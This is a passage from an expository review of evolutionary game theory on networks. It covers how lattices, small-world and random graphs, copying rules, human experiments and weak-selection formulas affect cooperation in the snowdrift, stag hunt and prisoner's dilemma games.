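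With the Moran rule, doves did better when players updated one at a time. Tomassini and colleagues' explanation is that when a player copies a dove, the two doves raise each other's payoffs, whereas when a player copies a hawk, the two hawks lower each other's. When everyone updates at once, the dove may turn into a hawk just as its neighbour copies it, and the new dove loses that support.

The Moran rule doesn't work with negative payoffs, so Tomassini and colleagues added C to every payoff when they used it. They note that this doesn't change the game's equilibria, but it does make copying less sensitive to payoffs. The highest possible payoff becomes G + C and the lowest (G + C)/2, so a hawk surrounded by doves is only twice as likely to be copied as a hawk surrounded by hawks. This weaker selection may explain some of the difference between the Moran and replicator results.

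### What happens to a pair of doves

Under the replicator rule, doves disappeared from the lattice and the small-world networks once r reached about 0.8, but some survived on the random graph. Tomassini and colleagues explain the difference by following two neighbouring doves surrounded by hawks.

They choose a pair because a lone dove fails on any of these networks when r is high. With eight hawk neighbours, it averages 1 − r, and each of those hawks averages (1 + r)/8. The dove earns more only when r is below 7/9, or about 0.78. A second dove raises the first one's payoff, but it also creates a new kind of neighbour, a hawk linked to both doves. These are the average payoffs when everyone has eight neighbours and no other doves are nearby:

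| Player | Average payoff | At r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dove in the pair | 1 − 7r/8 | 0.30 |
| Hawk linked to one of the doves | (1 + r)/8 | 0.23 |
| Hawk linked to both doves | (1 + r)/4 | 0.45 |

A hawk linked to only one of the two doves earns less than that dove when r is below 7/8, so it may copy the dove. A hawk linked to both earns more than either dove when r is above 2/3, so a dove may copy it. When r is between 2/3 and 7/8, whether the pair grows or shrinks depends on which happens first.

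On the lattice, two neighbouring doves share either two or four neighbours, depending on whether they sit diagonally or side by side. Tomassini and colleagues use the average of three, which leaves each dove with four hawks of its own. With asynchronous updating, the calculation for one of the doves goes as follows:

1. Each of its four own hawks picks this dove for comparison one time in eight, and then copies it with probability (7 − 8r)/[8(1 + r)].
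2. The dove picks one of the three shared hawks three times in eight, and then copies it with probability (9r − 6)/[8(1 + r)].
3. Each player is equally likely to be the next to update, so the dove is more likely to turn into a hawk than to convert one when

$$3(9r - 6) > 4(7 - 8r), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad r > \frac{46}{59} \approx 0.78.$$

Synchronous updating gives nearly the same limit, 0.775. The arrangement of the pair makes more difference. The calculated limit is 0.75 for doves side by side, who share four hawk neighbours, and 0.81 for doves on a diagonal, who share two.

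A hawk that neighbours both doves in a pair forms a triangle with them. Large random graphs contain very few triangles, so the two doves have almost no shared neighbours, and each earns more than every hawk around it until r reaches 7/8 (0.875). When r is between about 0.78 and 0.875, pairs of doves therefore tend to disappear on the lattice but can survive and spread on the random graph.

The same calculation explains why small worlds resemble the lattice. At p = 0.1, the clustering coefficient falls from 0.43 to about 0.31, but the limit for an average pair rises only from 0.78 to 0.80.

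The limit of 7/8 assumes that everyone on the random graph has eight neighbours, which isn't true of the graphs in the simulations. At r = 0.8, a hawk with five neighbours, one of them a dove from the pair, averages 0.36. If that dove has eight neighbours, it averages only 0.30, so it may copy the hawk. On a random graph with an average of eight neighbours, about half of such doves would be next to at least one hawk with five or fewer neighbours. Some pairs will therefore disappear even when r is below 7/8 and there are no triangles.

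### Rewired rings and the choice of baseline

Another 2006 study, *Networking Effects on Cooperation in Evolutionary Snowdrift Game* by Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, started with 1,000 players on a ring instead of a lattice and used ordinary Watts–Strogatz rewiring. The players also averaged their payoffs and followed the same replicator rule as those in Tomassini and colleagues' study, and they all updated at once.

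They report that a rewired network suppresses cooperation over a wide range of r compared with a well-mixed population. Compared with the ring, however, rewiring raised cooperation over a large range of r. Both findings agree with Tomassini and colleagues' results for this rule. In their study, even the random graph had fewer doves than a well-mixed population, but it kept some at values of r where the lattice had none. In the prisoner's dilemma with imitation of the best, by contrast, Masuda and Aihara found that rewiring lowered cooperation at intermediate temptations.

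Zhong and colleagues focus on two limits: a lower one below which defectors die out, so the ring has more cooperation than a well-mixed population, and an upper one above which cooperators die out. On rings where each player has k ≥ 6 neighbours, they found that the lower limit was close to 1/(k + 1) and the upper limit was close to 1 minus twice the lower limit.

The lower limit comes from a pair of defectors among cooperators. When r is below 1/(k + 1), every cooperator next to the pair, even one linked to both defectors, earns more than the defectors do. When r is between 1/(k + 1) and 1/k, only cooperators linked to just one of the defectors earn more. The pair can still disappear in principle, but Zhong and colleagues rarely saw this happen, even in runs of 300,000 steps.

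They don't derive the upper limit, but the lone dove offers an explanation. With k neighbours, it earns more than the hawks around it when

$$r < \frac{k-1}{k+1} = 1 - \frac{2}{k+1},$$

which is exactly what their relation between the two limits gives. For k = 8 the upper limit is 7/9, so the ring and Tomassini and colleagues' lattice lose their last cooperators at about the same point.

Rewiring widened the range of games in which the two strategies coexisted, lowering the lower limit and raising the upper one. With six neighbours, the lower limit fell from about 0.15 on the ring to about 0.1 on the fully rewired network. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to unequal numbers of neighbours, not to clustering. A defector with many neighbours loses little from having one defecting partner, so it is harder to displace. When two linked defectors on the ring have six neighbours each, a cooperator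 linked to one of them earns more than that defector if r is below 1/6. If the defector has twelve neighbours instead, r has to be below 1/13.

When players on Barabási–Albert networks added up their payoffs, well-connected cooperators drove defectors out of the snowdrift game. When players average their payoffs instead, a well-connected defector can prevent full cooperation.

Zhong and colleagues support their explanation with a formula in which rewiring affects the lower limit through the standard deviation of players' degrees. The formula fits the simulations closely. Both the limit and the standard deviation change quickly with the first few rewired links. At p = 0.01, the standard deviation has already reached 14% of its final value, while clustering has fallen by only 3%.

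Their argument against clustering is weaker. They point out that the lower limit falls when players on the ring have more neighbours, which increases clustering, and also when links are rewired, which reduces it. But the number of neighbours affects the limit directly, and rewiring changes degrees as well as clustering, so neither comparison isolates the effect of clustering. The explanation also covers only the two limits, and clustering could still affect how many players cooperate between them.

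### Changing only the clustering

Xu, Hui and Zheng, three members of the same group, later swapped links in three types of regular lattice while keeping every player's degree fixed (*Networking effects on evolutionary snowdrift game in networks with fixed degrees*, 2007). When players had few neighbours, clustering tended to reduce cooperation. So did the extent to which a player's neighbours share other neighbours, which creates loops of four players. Both effects weakened as the number of neighbours grew. Clustering can therefore lower cooperation in the snowdrift game even when all players have the same degree.

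It doesn't always do so, however. Morita also held degrees fixed, but swapped links to increase clustering and made payoffs affect copying less strongly. Clustering then increased the share of whichever strategy was already in the majority. With two of his four copying rules, the predicted share of cooperators is

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{k - C(k-1)}{k-2-C(k-1)}\left(\frac{1}{2} - r\right),$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Here C is the clustering coefficient. For four neighbours per player, the formula gives:

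| Population | Cooperators at r = 0.45 | Cooperators at r = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 55% | 45% |
| Network, C = 0 | 60% | 40% |
| Network, C = 0.25 | 63% | 37% |
| Network, C = 0.5 | 75% | 25% |

Clustering gives players more neighbours with their own strategy, which makes it harder for the two strategies to coexist. At C = 0.5, they coexist only when r is between 0.4 and 0.6, and above C = 2/3 only one can survive. Tomassini and colleagues had seen the same pattern with the Moran rule, under which the lattice favoured whichever strategy was more common on the random graph. With the replicator rule, they found that the lattice reduced the share of doves instead, as Roca and colleagues did when they compared rules.

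The copying rule also determines which strategy is in the majority. The formula above applies when a player reproduces in proportion to its payoff and replaces a random neighbour, or when two neighbours compete directly. Cooperators are then in the majority only when r is below 0.5. Morita's formulas give a threshold of r = 0.83 under death-birth updating with four neighbours, and 0.72 under the Moran rule. He found them by analogy and has not derived them, but they match his simulations well. If they are right, clustering raises cooperation over most of the snowdrift range under both rules and lowers it only when r is high.

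## Testing the whole range of games and update rules

In the snowdrift game, the same lattice can help cooperators under one copying rule and harm them under another. The early studies could not show how far this holds for other games, because most of them varied the payoffs along a single line in the game plane and tested only one or two copying rules.

| Games covered | Studies |
|---|---|
| S = 0, T above 1 | Nowak and May; Abramson and Kuperman; Masuda and Aihara; Durán and Mulet |
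| S = 1 − T, T above 1 | Hauert and Szabó; Kuperman and Risau-Gusman |
| S = 2 − T, T above 1 | Hauert and Doebeli; Tomassini and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues |
| One point, S = −0.5 and T = 2 | Cohen and colleagues, as one move of a repeated game |
| The whole plane | Hauert (2002); Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) |

None of the three lines enters the stag hunt. The most popular one, S = 0, covers only the edge of the prisoner's dilemma, where it borders the snowdrift game. A cooperator on that edge loses nothing by meeting a defector, so cooperators survive more easily there than anywhere else in the prisoner's dilemma.

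The border calculation for the eight-neighbour lattice shows how much easier. At S = 0 it gave a limit of T = 5/3 under imitation of the best. For other values of S, a cooperator on a straight border earns 5 + 3S and the defector facing it earns 3T, so the border advances when

$$T - S < \tfrac{5}{3},$$

a condition that Roca and colleagues also give. At S = 0 it holds for two thirds of the usual range of T. At S = −0.5 it holds only up to T = 1.17, and when S is below −2/3 it holds for no prisoner's dilemma at all. Over the whole prisoner's dilemma square, it holds for 2/9 of the games, or 22%. Someone who looked only at S = 0 would think that cooperation spreads in most prisoner's dilemmas, when it spreads in fewer than a quarter.

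With noisy copying, the favourable region is far smaller. Hauert and Szabó's diagonal line enters the square, but on the square lattice their cooperators died out once S fell to only about −0.02.

### A grid of 1,681 games

Roca and colleagues sampled the whole plane at steps of 0.05 in both S and T, giving a grid of 41 × 41 games. For each game they ran 100 populations of 10,000 players, each with a new random arrangement of strategies and, where the network was random, a new network. Half the players started as cooperators. Each run lasted 10,000 rounds, and if neither strategy had taken over by then, they averaged the share of cooperators over the last tenth of the run.

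They compared lattices with four, six and eight neighbours per player (clustering coefficients 0, 0.4 and 0.43) with random regular graphs of the same degree and with a well-mixed population. On each network they tried the replicator rule, the Moran rule, imitation of the best, and a "multiple replicator" rule, under which a player compares itself with all its neighbours at once and so changes strategy more often. They used the Fermi rule separately, to vary the strength of selection.

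To summarise so many games, they averaged the share of cooperators over each of the four squares. For a well-mixed population that starts with half its members cooperating, this index is 1 in harmony and 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. It is 0.5 in the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, because the formula for x_e treats the two halves of each square symmetrically. A network helps cooperation in a game if it raises the index above its well-mixed value.

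The lattices with six and eight neighbours had the following effects:

| Copying rule | Stag hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Large gain | Smaller loss | Almost no change |
| Multiple replicator | Large gain | Smaller loss | Almost no change |
| Moran | Small gain | Little change | Little change |
| Imitate the best | Almost full cooperation | Gain | Gain |

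The stag hunt is the only dilemma in which cooperation rose under all four rules. In the prisoner's dilemma it rose notably only under imitation of the best, the rule Nowak and May used. Roca and colleagues therefore reject the common view that a lattice reliably helps cooperators in that game.

This is compatible with the phase diagrams for noisy copying, in which cooperators survive in some prisoner's dilemmas. On the grid, the first prisoner's dilemma inside the square has T = 1.05 and S = −0.05. All the games in which Hauert and Szabó found surviving cooperators on the square lattice lie between that point and the corner of the square. The grid is too coarse to detect these games, and they cover too little of the square to affect its average much.

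A grid of parameter values can also include special values at which payoffs tie. Along S = 0, with eight neighbours and imitation of the best, Roca and colleagues found an isolated jump at T = 1.4 that was absent at 1.3999 and 1.4001. At T = 1.4, a cooperator with seven cooperating neighbours earns the same as a defector with five, because 5 × 1.4 = 7. A tie of this kind may also have caused Abramson and Kuperman's dip at T = 1.2.

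### One rule, two games

The grid also helps resolve the conflict between Nowak and May, who found that a lattice helped cooperators, and Hauert and Doebeli, who found that it often harmed them. Hauert and Doebeli attributed the harm to the way clusters grow in the snowdrift game. In their later review, Roca and colleagues object that this explanation would require a sudden change at S = 0, the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game, where neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change suddenly.

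They reran both studies under both rules. With the rule held fixed, the lattice affected the two games similarly, helping cooperators when T was low and harming them when it was high. The effect switched from help to harm at about T = 1.7 under imitation of the best, but at only about 1.15 under the replicator rule. So the results of the two original studies differed mainly because the studies used different rules.

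### How much of the effect comes from clustering?

With four neighbours per player, the lattice has no triangles, and it gave much the same results as the random regular graph. Under imitation of the best, even the boundaries between outcomes on the game plane were in the same places. With six or eight neighbours, the lattice and the random graph differed sharply. Roca and colleagues conclude that clustering must be high for a spatial arrangement to have any effect beyond that of limiting each player to a few lasting partners.

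Limiting the number of partners affects cooperation by itself, and this effect too depends on the update rule. Under the replicator rule, random regular graphs changed cooperation slightly, and the change was smaller when players had more neighbours. Under imitation of the best, the effect grew with the number of neighbours in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game but shrank in the prisoner's dilemma.

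The conclusion about clustering is probably right for the plane as a whole, but not for every game on it. In Kuperman and Risau-Gusman's prisoner's dilemmas, cooperators did much better on the four-neighbour lattice than on a random network, although neither had many triangles. Longer paths and loops of four may help cooperators on the other lattices too.

In their review, Roca and colleagues limit their claim to networks whose structure repeats evenly throughout, so that cooperation can spread through triangles from one neighbourhood to the next. They accept the lattice of four-player groups as an exception.

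### Small worlds: the same result, sooner

Roca and colleagues built small-world networks by reshuffling 1% of a lattice's links while keeping each player's number of neighbours the same. On a lattice of 10,000 players with eight neighbours each, that moves about 400 of the 40,000 links. Clustering falls only from 0.43 to about 0.42, but routes across the network become much shorter.

The final share of cooperators hardly changed under any of the four rules, and the differences showed up only in the averages for each square. Reshuffling more links gave very similar results as long as clustering stayed high. However, populations on small worlds settled sooner. Roca and colleagues suggest that shortcuts help clusters of cooperators spread to distant parts of the network. Masuda and Aihara had also found faster settling with little change in the level of cooperation, but in only a few games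 and with one family of copying rules.

This result doesn't hold for rings, where clusters can grow only at their two ends. Lightly rewiring a ring changed the final level of cooperation in several experiments, including those by Abramson and Kuperman and by Manfredi and colleagues.

### Local and global shares of cooperators

Why should the same lattice help cooperators in the stag hunt and harm them in the snowdrift game? Roca and colleagues start from the payoffs. In a well-mixed population, everyone faces the global share of cooperators, x. On a network, each player faces a local share, x̂, among its own k neighbours. If it cooperates it earns

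$$\pi_C = k\,[\hat x + (1-\hat x)S],$$

and if it defects it earns

$$\pi_D = k\,\hat x\,T.$$

Suppose the local share of cooperators, x̂, is higher than the global share, x. In the stag hunt, cooperators increase when their share is above x_e, so if x is below x_e but x̂ is above it, cooperation spreads on the network but disappears in the well-mixed population. In the snowdrift game, the population stops changing when x̂ reaches x_e. At that point x is still below x_e, so there are fewer cooperators than without a network. In harmony and the prisoner's dilemma, one strategy does better at any share, so a higher local share doesn't change the outcome.

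For example, when S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, x_e is 0.65, so a well-mixed population that starts half cooperative ends in full defection. Roca and colleagues show a run with the same starting share, on a lattice with eight neighbours and the replicator rule, that ends in full cooperation. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours disappear in the first rounds, while those with many convert the players around them. Because of the lattice's triangles, each convert also has a high share of cooperators among its neighbours.

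Clustering raises the local share only around cooperators, and lowers it around defectors. It can't raise it for everyone when all players have the same number of neighbours, k, because each cooperator then counts towards the local share of exactly k others, so the average local share always equals the global share. Roca and colleagues' review puts the point more precisely, in terms of the local shares that players at the edge of a cluster face.

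Clustering gives both strategies more partners of their own kind, which favours cooperators because they earn more with one another (R = 1) than defectors do (P = 0). On a straight border where each player has eight neighbours, 5/8 of a cooperator's neighbours are cooperators, compared with 3/8 of a defector's. With these shares, cooperators earn more than defectors when T − S < 5/3, as before. In a well-mixed population with equal numbers of each strategy, they earn more only when T − S < 1.

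The same calculation predicts that cooperators can advance in some prisoner's dilemmas, and they do advance under imitation of the best. Random copying disrupts the advance by roughening the border between cooperators and defectors. In the snowdrift game, a small group of cooperators raises the payoffs of nearby defectors more than its own and breaks up. Roca and colleagues add that this process never gets beyond its first stages, which is why the loss of cooperation in the snowdrift game is smaller than the gain in the stag hunt.

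### Starting shares, timing and noise

Under imitation of the best, the boundary between full cooperation and full defection was the same whether a third, a half or two thirds of the players started as cooperators. On the eight-neighbour lattice, a two-by-three block of cooperators is enough for cooperation to spread, because the middle of its longer side behaves like a straight border. Among 10,000 players placed at random, the expected number of such blocks is about 27 when a third cooperate, but only 0.02 when a tenth do. The starting share therefore matters little only when it is high enough for these blocks to form by chance, which fits Kuperman and Risau-Gusman's finding that cooperators often died out on lattices when they started at 10%.

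With the replicator rule, the boundary in the stag hunt did move with the starting share of cooperators, but the lattice still ended with more cooperation than a well-mixed population for all three starting shares.

Whether players updated all at once or one at a time mattered less than is often assumed. In 1993 Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance showed that cooperation in one of Nowak and May's games vanished when players updated one at a time, and researchers have often cited the result as a warning. Roca and colleagues found virtually no difference between the two kinds of timing under the replicator rule. Under imitation of the best, the important differences were mainly in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3, the region that includes Huberman and Glance's game.

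Weakening selection changed the results more. Under the Fermi rule with β = 10, the results on the lattice were much like those under the replicator rule. At β = 1 and β = 0.1, the lattice had less and less effect. The contrast between the stag hunt and the snowdrift game also faded, and games of the two kinds with the same T − S began to gain or lose cooperators together.

### The earlier survey of the plane

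Hauert surveyed many of the same games in 2002 and concluded that the effects of lattices barely depended on the copying rule. Roca and colleagues give two reasons for setting that conclusion aside.

Hauert's runs were too short. Roca and colleagues put them at 48 steps, for populations of 51 × 51 players, although Hauert's paper describes measurements after 24 rounds. Roca and colleagues found that populations of this size need well over 1,000 steps to settle when copying is random. Hauert had kept the runs short so that clusters would not have time to spread round the lattice and meet themselves. Roca and colleagues reply that near the boundary in the stag hunt, clusters have to spread that far before the outcome is known, and that the way to check for effects of size is to simulate larger populations.

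Hauert also compared lattices only with well-mixed populations, not with random regular graphs, so his survey could not isolate the effect of spatial arrangement.

The short runs explain at least one difference in the results. Hauert reported that lattices evened out the influence of the starting share of cooperators in the stag hunt, but the longer runs ended with more cooperation whatever that share was.

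### What equal numbers of neighbours leave untested

In every network in this survey, all players had the same number of neighbours. Its findings about clustering therefore don't depend on whether players add up or average their payoffs, or on setting P = 0, except that under some rules these choices make selection stronger or weaker.

The survey does not, however, cover hubs or ordinary Watts–Strogatz rewiring. In their review, Roca and colleagues add maps of the game plane for Erdős–Rényi and Barabási–Albert networks with an average of eight neighbours. Under the replicator rule, more unequal degrees clearly raised cooperation in the snowdrift game and had weaker effects in the other games. Under imitation of the best, they again raised cooperation in the snowdrift game but reduced it in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation under this rule seemed to peak on the moderately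 unequal Erdős–Rényi networks.

So the effect of hubs also depends on the update rule. These maps assume P = 0 and could look different with another value of P.

### Choosing the best reply instead of copying

Under all these rules, players copy one another. In *Promotion of cooperation on networks* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), players instead chose the best reply to what their neighbours did in the previous round, an assumption that economists often prefer. Each player revised its choice with probability 0.1 per round, because if all players revised at once, the population could flip endlessly between full cooperation and full defection.

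When half the players started as cooperators, lattices, small worlds, random graphs and two kinds of scale-free network all gave nearly the same results as a well-mixed population.

Part of this follows from the rule itself. In the prisoner's dilemma the best reply is always to defect, so no network could have helped. In the snowdrift game, a player with m cooperating neighbours out of k should cooperate when

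$$\frac{m}{k} < \frac{S}{S+T-1} = x_e.$$

Since m is a whole number, the share of cooperators changes in steps as the payoffs change. A step may lie above or below the smooth curve for a well-mixed population, but the average share over the whole square was the same as in a well-mixed population. These steps explain why Sysi-Aho and colleagues, who studied best replies on a lattice in 2005, found more cooperation than in a well-mixed population in some snowdrift games and less in others.

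In the stag hunt, the network did affect the outcome when the starting share of cooperators was not one half. For example, when S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, x_e is 0.43, and a well-mixed population that starts with a third of players cooperating ends in full defection. Roca and colleagues show a run on the eight-neighbour lattice that starts with the same share and ends in full cooperation.

The geometry of the clusters explains it:

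- *On a straight border*, a defector has three cooperating neighbours. It would earn 3 + 5S = 0 by cooperating and 3T = 0.6 by defecting, so it stays. The cooperators on the border stay too, and nothing moves.
- *At a kink in the border*, a defector has four cooperating neighbours and four defecting ones. It would earn 4 + 4S = 1.6 by cooperating and 4T = 0.8 by defecting, so it switches. The kink moves along and the border advances.

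At a kink, the strategy that earns more against an even split of cooperating and defecting neighbours wins, so cooperation wins when S > T − 1 and defection wins when S < T − 1. The starting share of cooperators does not affect which strategy wins, provided that some clusters survive the first rounds.

This can hurt cooperation as easily as help it. When two thirds of the players start as cooperators, the lattice leads to defection in games where a well-mixed population would end in cooperation. Clustering plays no part, because the diagonal borders of a four-neighbour lattice follow the same condition as the kinks. With eight neighbours, some runs froze with both strategies present, but this became rare in larger populations. Random and scale-free networks showed the same pattern more weakly, and Roca and colleagues have no firm explanation for that.

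The claim that lattices help cooperation in the stag hunt under every rule therefore applies only to the imitation rules. If players choose their best reply, lattices can help or hurt cooperation, depending on the starting conditions.

### Small worlds in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people copy successful neighbours, choose best replies or do neither. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, had people play on the kinds of network that the early simulations used. Each network was a ring, a small world or a random network of 18 people with an average of four neighbours, and a run lasted about 80 rounds.

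In the stag hunt, people tended to settle on joint cooperation on all three networks, most often on the small world. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was hard to reach on any network and lowest on the small world. Clustering and path length both significantly affected individual choices, and Cassar suggests that their combination brings small worlds to equilibrium fastest.

These results agree with simulations in which shortcuts speed up whichever strategy is winning, but the evidence is weak. Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013), in *Coordination on Networks*, note that Cassar's stag hunt results come from only ten runs, and they doubt that the small differences between networks are statistically significant. The networks were also too small to differ much. On a ring of 18 people with four neighbours each, two people are on average only 2.6 links apart, so shortcuts can't shorten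 paths much. In a random network of that size, more than a fifth of the possible triangles appear by chance.

Antonioni and colleagues ran a stag hunt with 80 people in groups of 20. Everyone had five neighbours, either on a random network with a clustering coefficient of 0.15 or on one made of tight five-person groups, with a coefficient of 0.6. Stag was the better choice only if more than two thirds of one's neighbours also chose it. Cooperation did not differ significantly between the two networks by the end, although simulated players who always chose the best reply had produced a gap of about 31%. People became more likely to choose the stag as more of their neighbours did, but they did not switch abruptly at two thirds, and they tended to repeat their previous choice. When simulated players followed this rule, the gap vanished.

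This experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from clustering, because more than 80% of the players chose the stag in the first round. That was already above the two-thirds threshold, so a well-mixed population would also have reached full cooperation. The tight groups rarely trapped people in the worse outcome, though in two of the eight clustered networks some groups settled on the stag and others on the safe choice.

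Older experiments on rings suggest the opposite of what the imitation models predict. As Antonioni and colleagues recount, Keser and colleagues found that people with one neighbour on each side mostly settled on the safe choice, while people who all played one another mostly reached the better outcome. Two other research groups also found less efficient coordination on rings. The best-reply model may explain these results, because people usually start these games with a large majority choosing the stag, and in the model local interaction can only hold cooperation back from such a start.

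### Large prisoner's dilemmas with people

*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) tested Nowak and May's model more directly by placing 169 people on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. Mutual cooperation paid 7 cents, defecting against a cooperator paid 10, and every other outcome paid nothing, which corresponds to S = 0 and T = 1.43. After each round, people saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

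On a fixed lattice, cooperation started above 50% and fell to roughly 20% within about 25 rounds. When the researchers gave everyone new neighbours after every round, cooperation stayed at about 20%. In a second run on a fixed lattice, cooperation started at 32% and fell to the same level. In simulations on a lattice of this size, where players copied their highest-scoring neighbour, cooperation either disappeared or became nearly universal, and never ended at 20%.

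More than 70% of people's choices matched those of their most successful neighbour, but Grujić and colleagues found about as many matches after shuffling people's positions in the data. Matches were likely to occur by chance because there were only two choices and most people defected most of the time, so the high rate is not evidence that people imitated the best.

People responded instead to what their neighbours did. Those who had just cooperated were more likely to do so again if many neighbours had cooperated, but those who had just defected were no more likely to cooperate when surrounded by cooperators, and perhaps slightly less. Grujić and colleagues call this moody conditional cooperation and classed 125 of the 169 people this way in the first run. This behaviour removes the process that lets clusters of cooperators grow in the models. A defector beside a cluster does not join it,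 and a cooperator on the edge sees fewer cooperators than one inside and so is more likely to defect.

The result also held across many small groups. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed 25 groups of 16 people on 4 × 4 lattices. Fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds and ten had new neighbours each round, but cooperation did not differ significantly between the two sets of groups. Here people did copy the best neighbour slightly more often than expected by chance. They also changed strategy quite often when all their neighbours had made the same choice as them, which breaks up clusters. When Grujić and colleagues simulated three update rules with values fitted to these choices, fixed neighbours gave cooperators no advantage, even in much larger populations.

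In the largest of these experiments, hubs made no difference to cooperation either. Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012), in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, placed 625 people on a four-neighbour lattice and 604 on a network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The payoffs were the same as on the 13 × 13 lattice. Cooperation fell almost identically on both networks, from about 60% to about 30% over 51 rounds. The payoffs people saw their neighbours earn did not predict their own next choices.

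However, the comparison between the two networks was a weaker test than it looks, because people saw their neighbours' earnings *per link* rather than in total. In the simulations, hubs help cooperators mainly when payoffs are totals, so even players who copied successful neighbours might have gained little from these hubs. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues can still argue that payoffs of any kind had little influence on people's choices, but they did not test how people respond to seeing a hub's large total earnings.

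Not all experiments have found that people ignore payoffs. *Do people imitate when making decisions* reports 50-round games on 4 × 4 lattices, in which some groups saw their neighbours' earnings and others saw only their actions. Those who saw earnings imitated more successful neighbours, and did so more strongly when the gap in earnings was larger. Showing earnings can't fully explain the difference from the results on larger lattices, because people there saw them too.

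The choice of game may matter as much as the behaviour. With eight neighbours, T = 1.43 is low enough for cooperation to spread if everyone imitates the best. But on the four-neighbour lattice, simulated cooperators who copied with moderate noise (K = 0.4) died out once T passed 1.073. The largest experiment would therefore also have ended with little cooperation if people had copied their neighbours a little carelessly. *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* argues more generally that earlier experiments combined payoffs and networks for which theory predicts no benefit. In its experiments, people on rings could pay 10 units per neighbour to give each neighbour a fixed benefit, and a fixed network could keep cooperation stable under the right conditions.

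## Exact results when payoffs matter little

Under weak selection, when payoffs barely affect who is copied, formulas can replace simulations. They show that if everyone has the same number of neighbours, clustering has no effect on whether selection favours cooperation, which few of the simulations would suggest.

Most simulations started with many cooperators and counted how many were left. The formulas instead give the probability that cooperation takes over the whole population, starting from a single cooperator at a random place among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no influence, this probability would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that.

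### One more cooperating neighbour

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the game in which a cooperator pays c to give each neighbour b. Their main update rule is death-birth updating, which Cameron and Cintrón-Arias also used. A random player dies, and a neighbour fills the empty place with a copy of itself. Each neighbour's chance is proportional to its fitness, 1 − w + wπ, where π is its accumulated payoff and w is close to zero under weak selection. Ohtsuki and colleagues found that in a large population, selection favours cooperation when

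$$\frac{b}{c} > k.$$

To see why, suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. Cooperators tend to be near other cooperators, because strategies spread between neighbours. Under weak selection, the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, not counting the empty place. It therefore receives b more than the defector, but loses c for each of its k neighbours. Its payoff is higher than the defector's if b is greater than ck.

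Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule on rings, lattices, random regular graphs, ordinary random graphs and scale-free networks, taking k as the average degree where degrees varied. The rule fitted well, though cooperators often needed b/c to be slightly above k, especially in the smaller populations.

Other update rules give different thresholds. If the player may also keep its own strategy, which makes this the Moran rule with weak selection, b/c must exceed k + 2. Under birth-death updating, which Chowdhury used, a player reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a neighbour. Selection then never favours cooperation when everyone has the same number of equally strong links. The competitors are a cooperator and a defector who are linked to each other. Among their other neighbours, the cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector does, but the defector also has the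 cooperator as a neighbour, so both receive the same benefits and only the cooperator bears the cost c.

### The network as a change of game

In *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) extended the analysis to other games. They found that a large random regular graph acts like a well-mixed population playing a slightly different game, in which S is higher by an amount D and T is lower by the same amount. The advantage of cooperators over defectors becomes

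$$f_C - f_D = (1-x)\,S + x\,(1-T) + D,$$

so the network adds the same amount at every share of cooperators x. With R = 1 and P = 0, the formulas that Cassese (2018) prints in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* become

$$D_{\text{death-birth}} = \frac{k+1+S-T}{(k+1)(k-2)}, \qquad D_{\text{Moran}} = \frac{k+3+3(S-T)}{(k+3)(k-2)}, \qquad D_{\text{Fermi}} = \frac{1+S-T}{k-2}.$$

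The Fermi rule, which Ohtsuki and Nowak call pairwise comparison, has the same D as birth-death updating. (When Roca and colleagues restate these results, they swap the labels of the first two formulas.)

Take a prisoner's dilemma with S = −0.1 and T = 1.1, in which the benefit is 11 times the cost, and give every player eight neighbours:

| Update rule | D | New S | New T | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
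| Death-birth | 0.144 | 0.044 | 0.956 | Everyone cooperates |
| Moran | 0.112 | 0.012 | 0.988 | Everyone cooperates |
| Fermi | −0.033 | −0.133 | 1.133 | Everyone defects |

Under the first two rules the dilemma disappears, because the new game is a harmony game. This agrees with the thresholds of 8 and 10 for b/c. Under the Fermi rule the dilemma gets slightly worse.

A prisoner's dilemma can also turn into one of the other games. With S = −0.05, T = 1.3 and death-birth updating, D is about 0.142. Adding D to S and subtracting it from T gives S = 0.092 and T = 1.158. These values define a snowdrift game, and the population settles at about 37% cooperators.

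In the snowdrift game, death-birth updating and the Moran rule always raise the share of cooperators. The Fermi rule, a form of pairwise comparison, raises it when r is below 1/2 and lowers it when r is above 1/2. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that this broadly agrees with Hauert and Doebeli's finding that a lattice often harms cooperators, since one of the rules in that study is equivalent to pairwise comparison.

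These results rest on pair approximation, which assumes that a player's strategy depends directly only on its neighbours' strategies. The approximation works well when the network has few short loops, so it cannot show the effect of clustering.

### Meeting times of random walks

Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) removed that restriction in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, deriving the exact threshold for b/c on any network under death-birth updating and weak selection, with averaged payoffs.

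When a place becomes empty, the players who compete to fill it are two steps apart. A cooperator loses c, and its rival two steps away loses c only if it also cooperates. The cooperator receives benefits from players one step away, while the rival receives them from its own neighbours, who are three steps from the first cooperator. So we need to know how often players one, two and three steps apart share a strategy.

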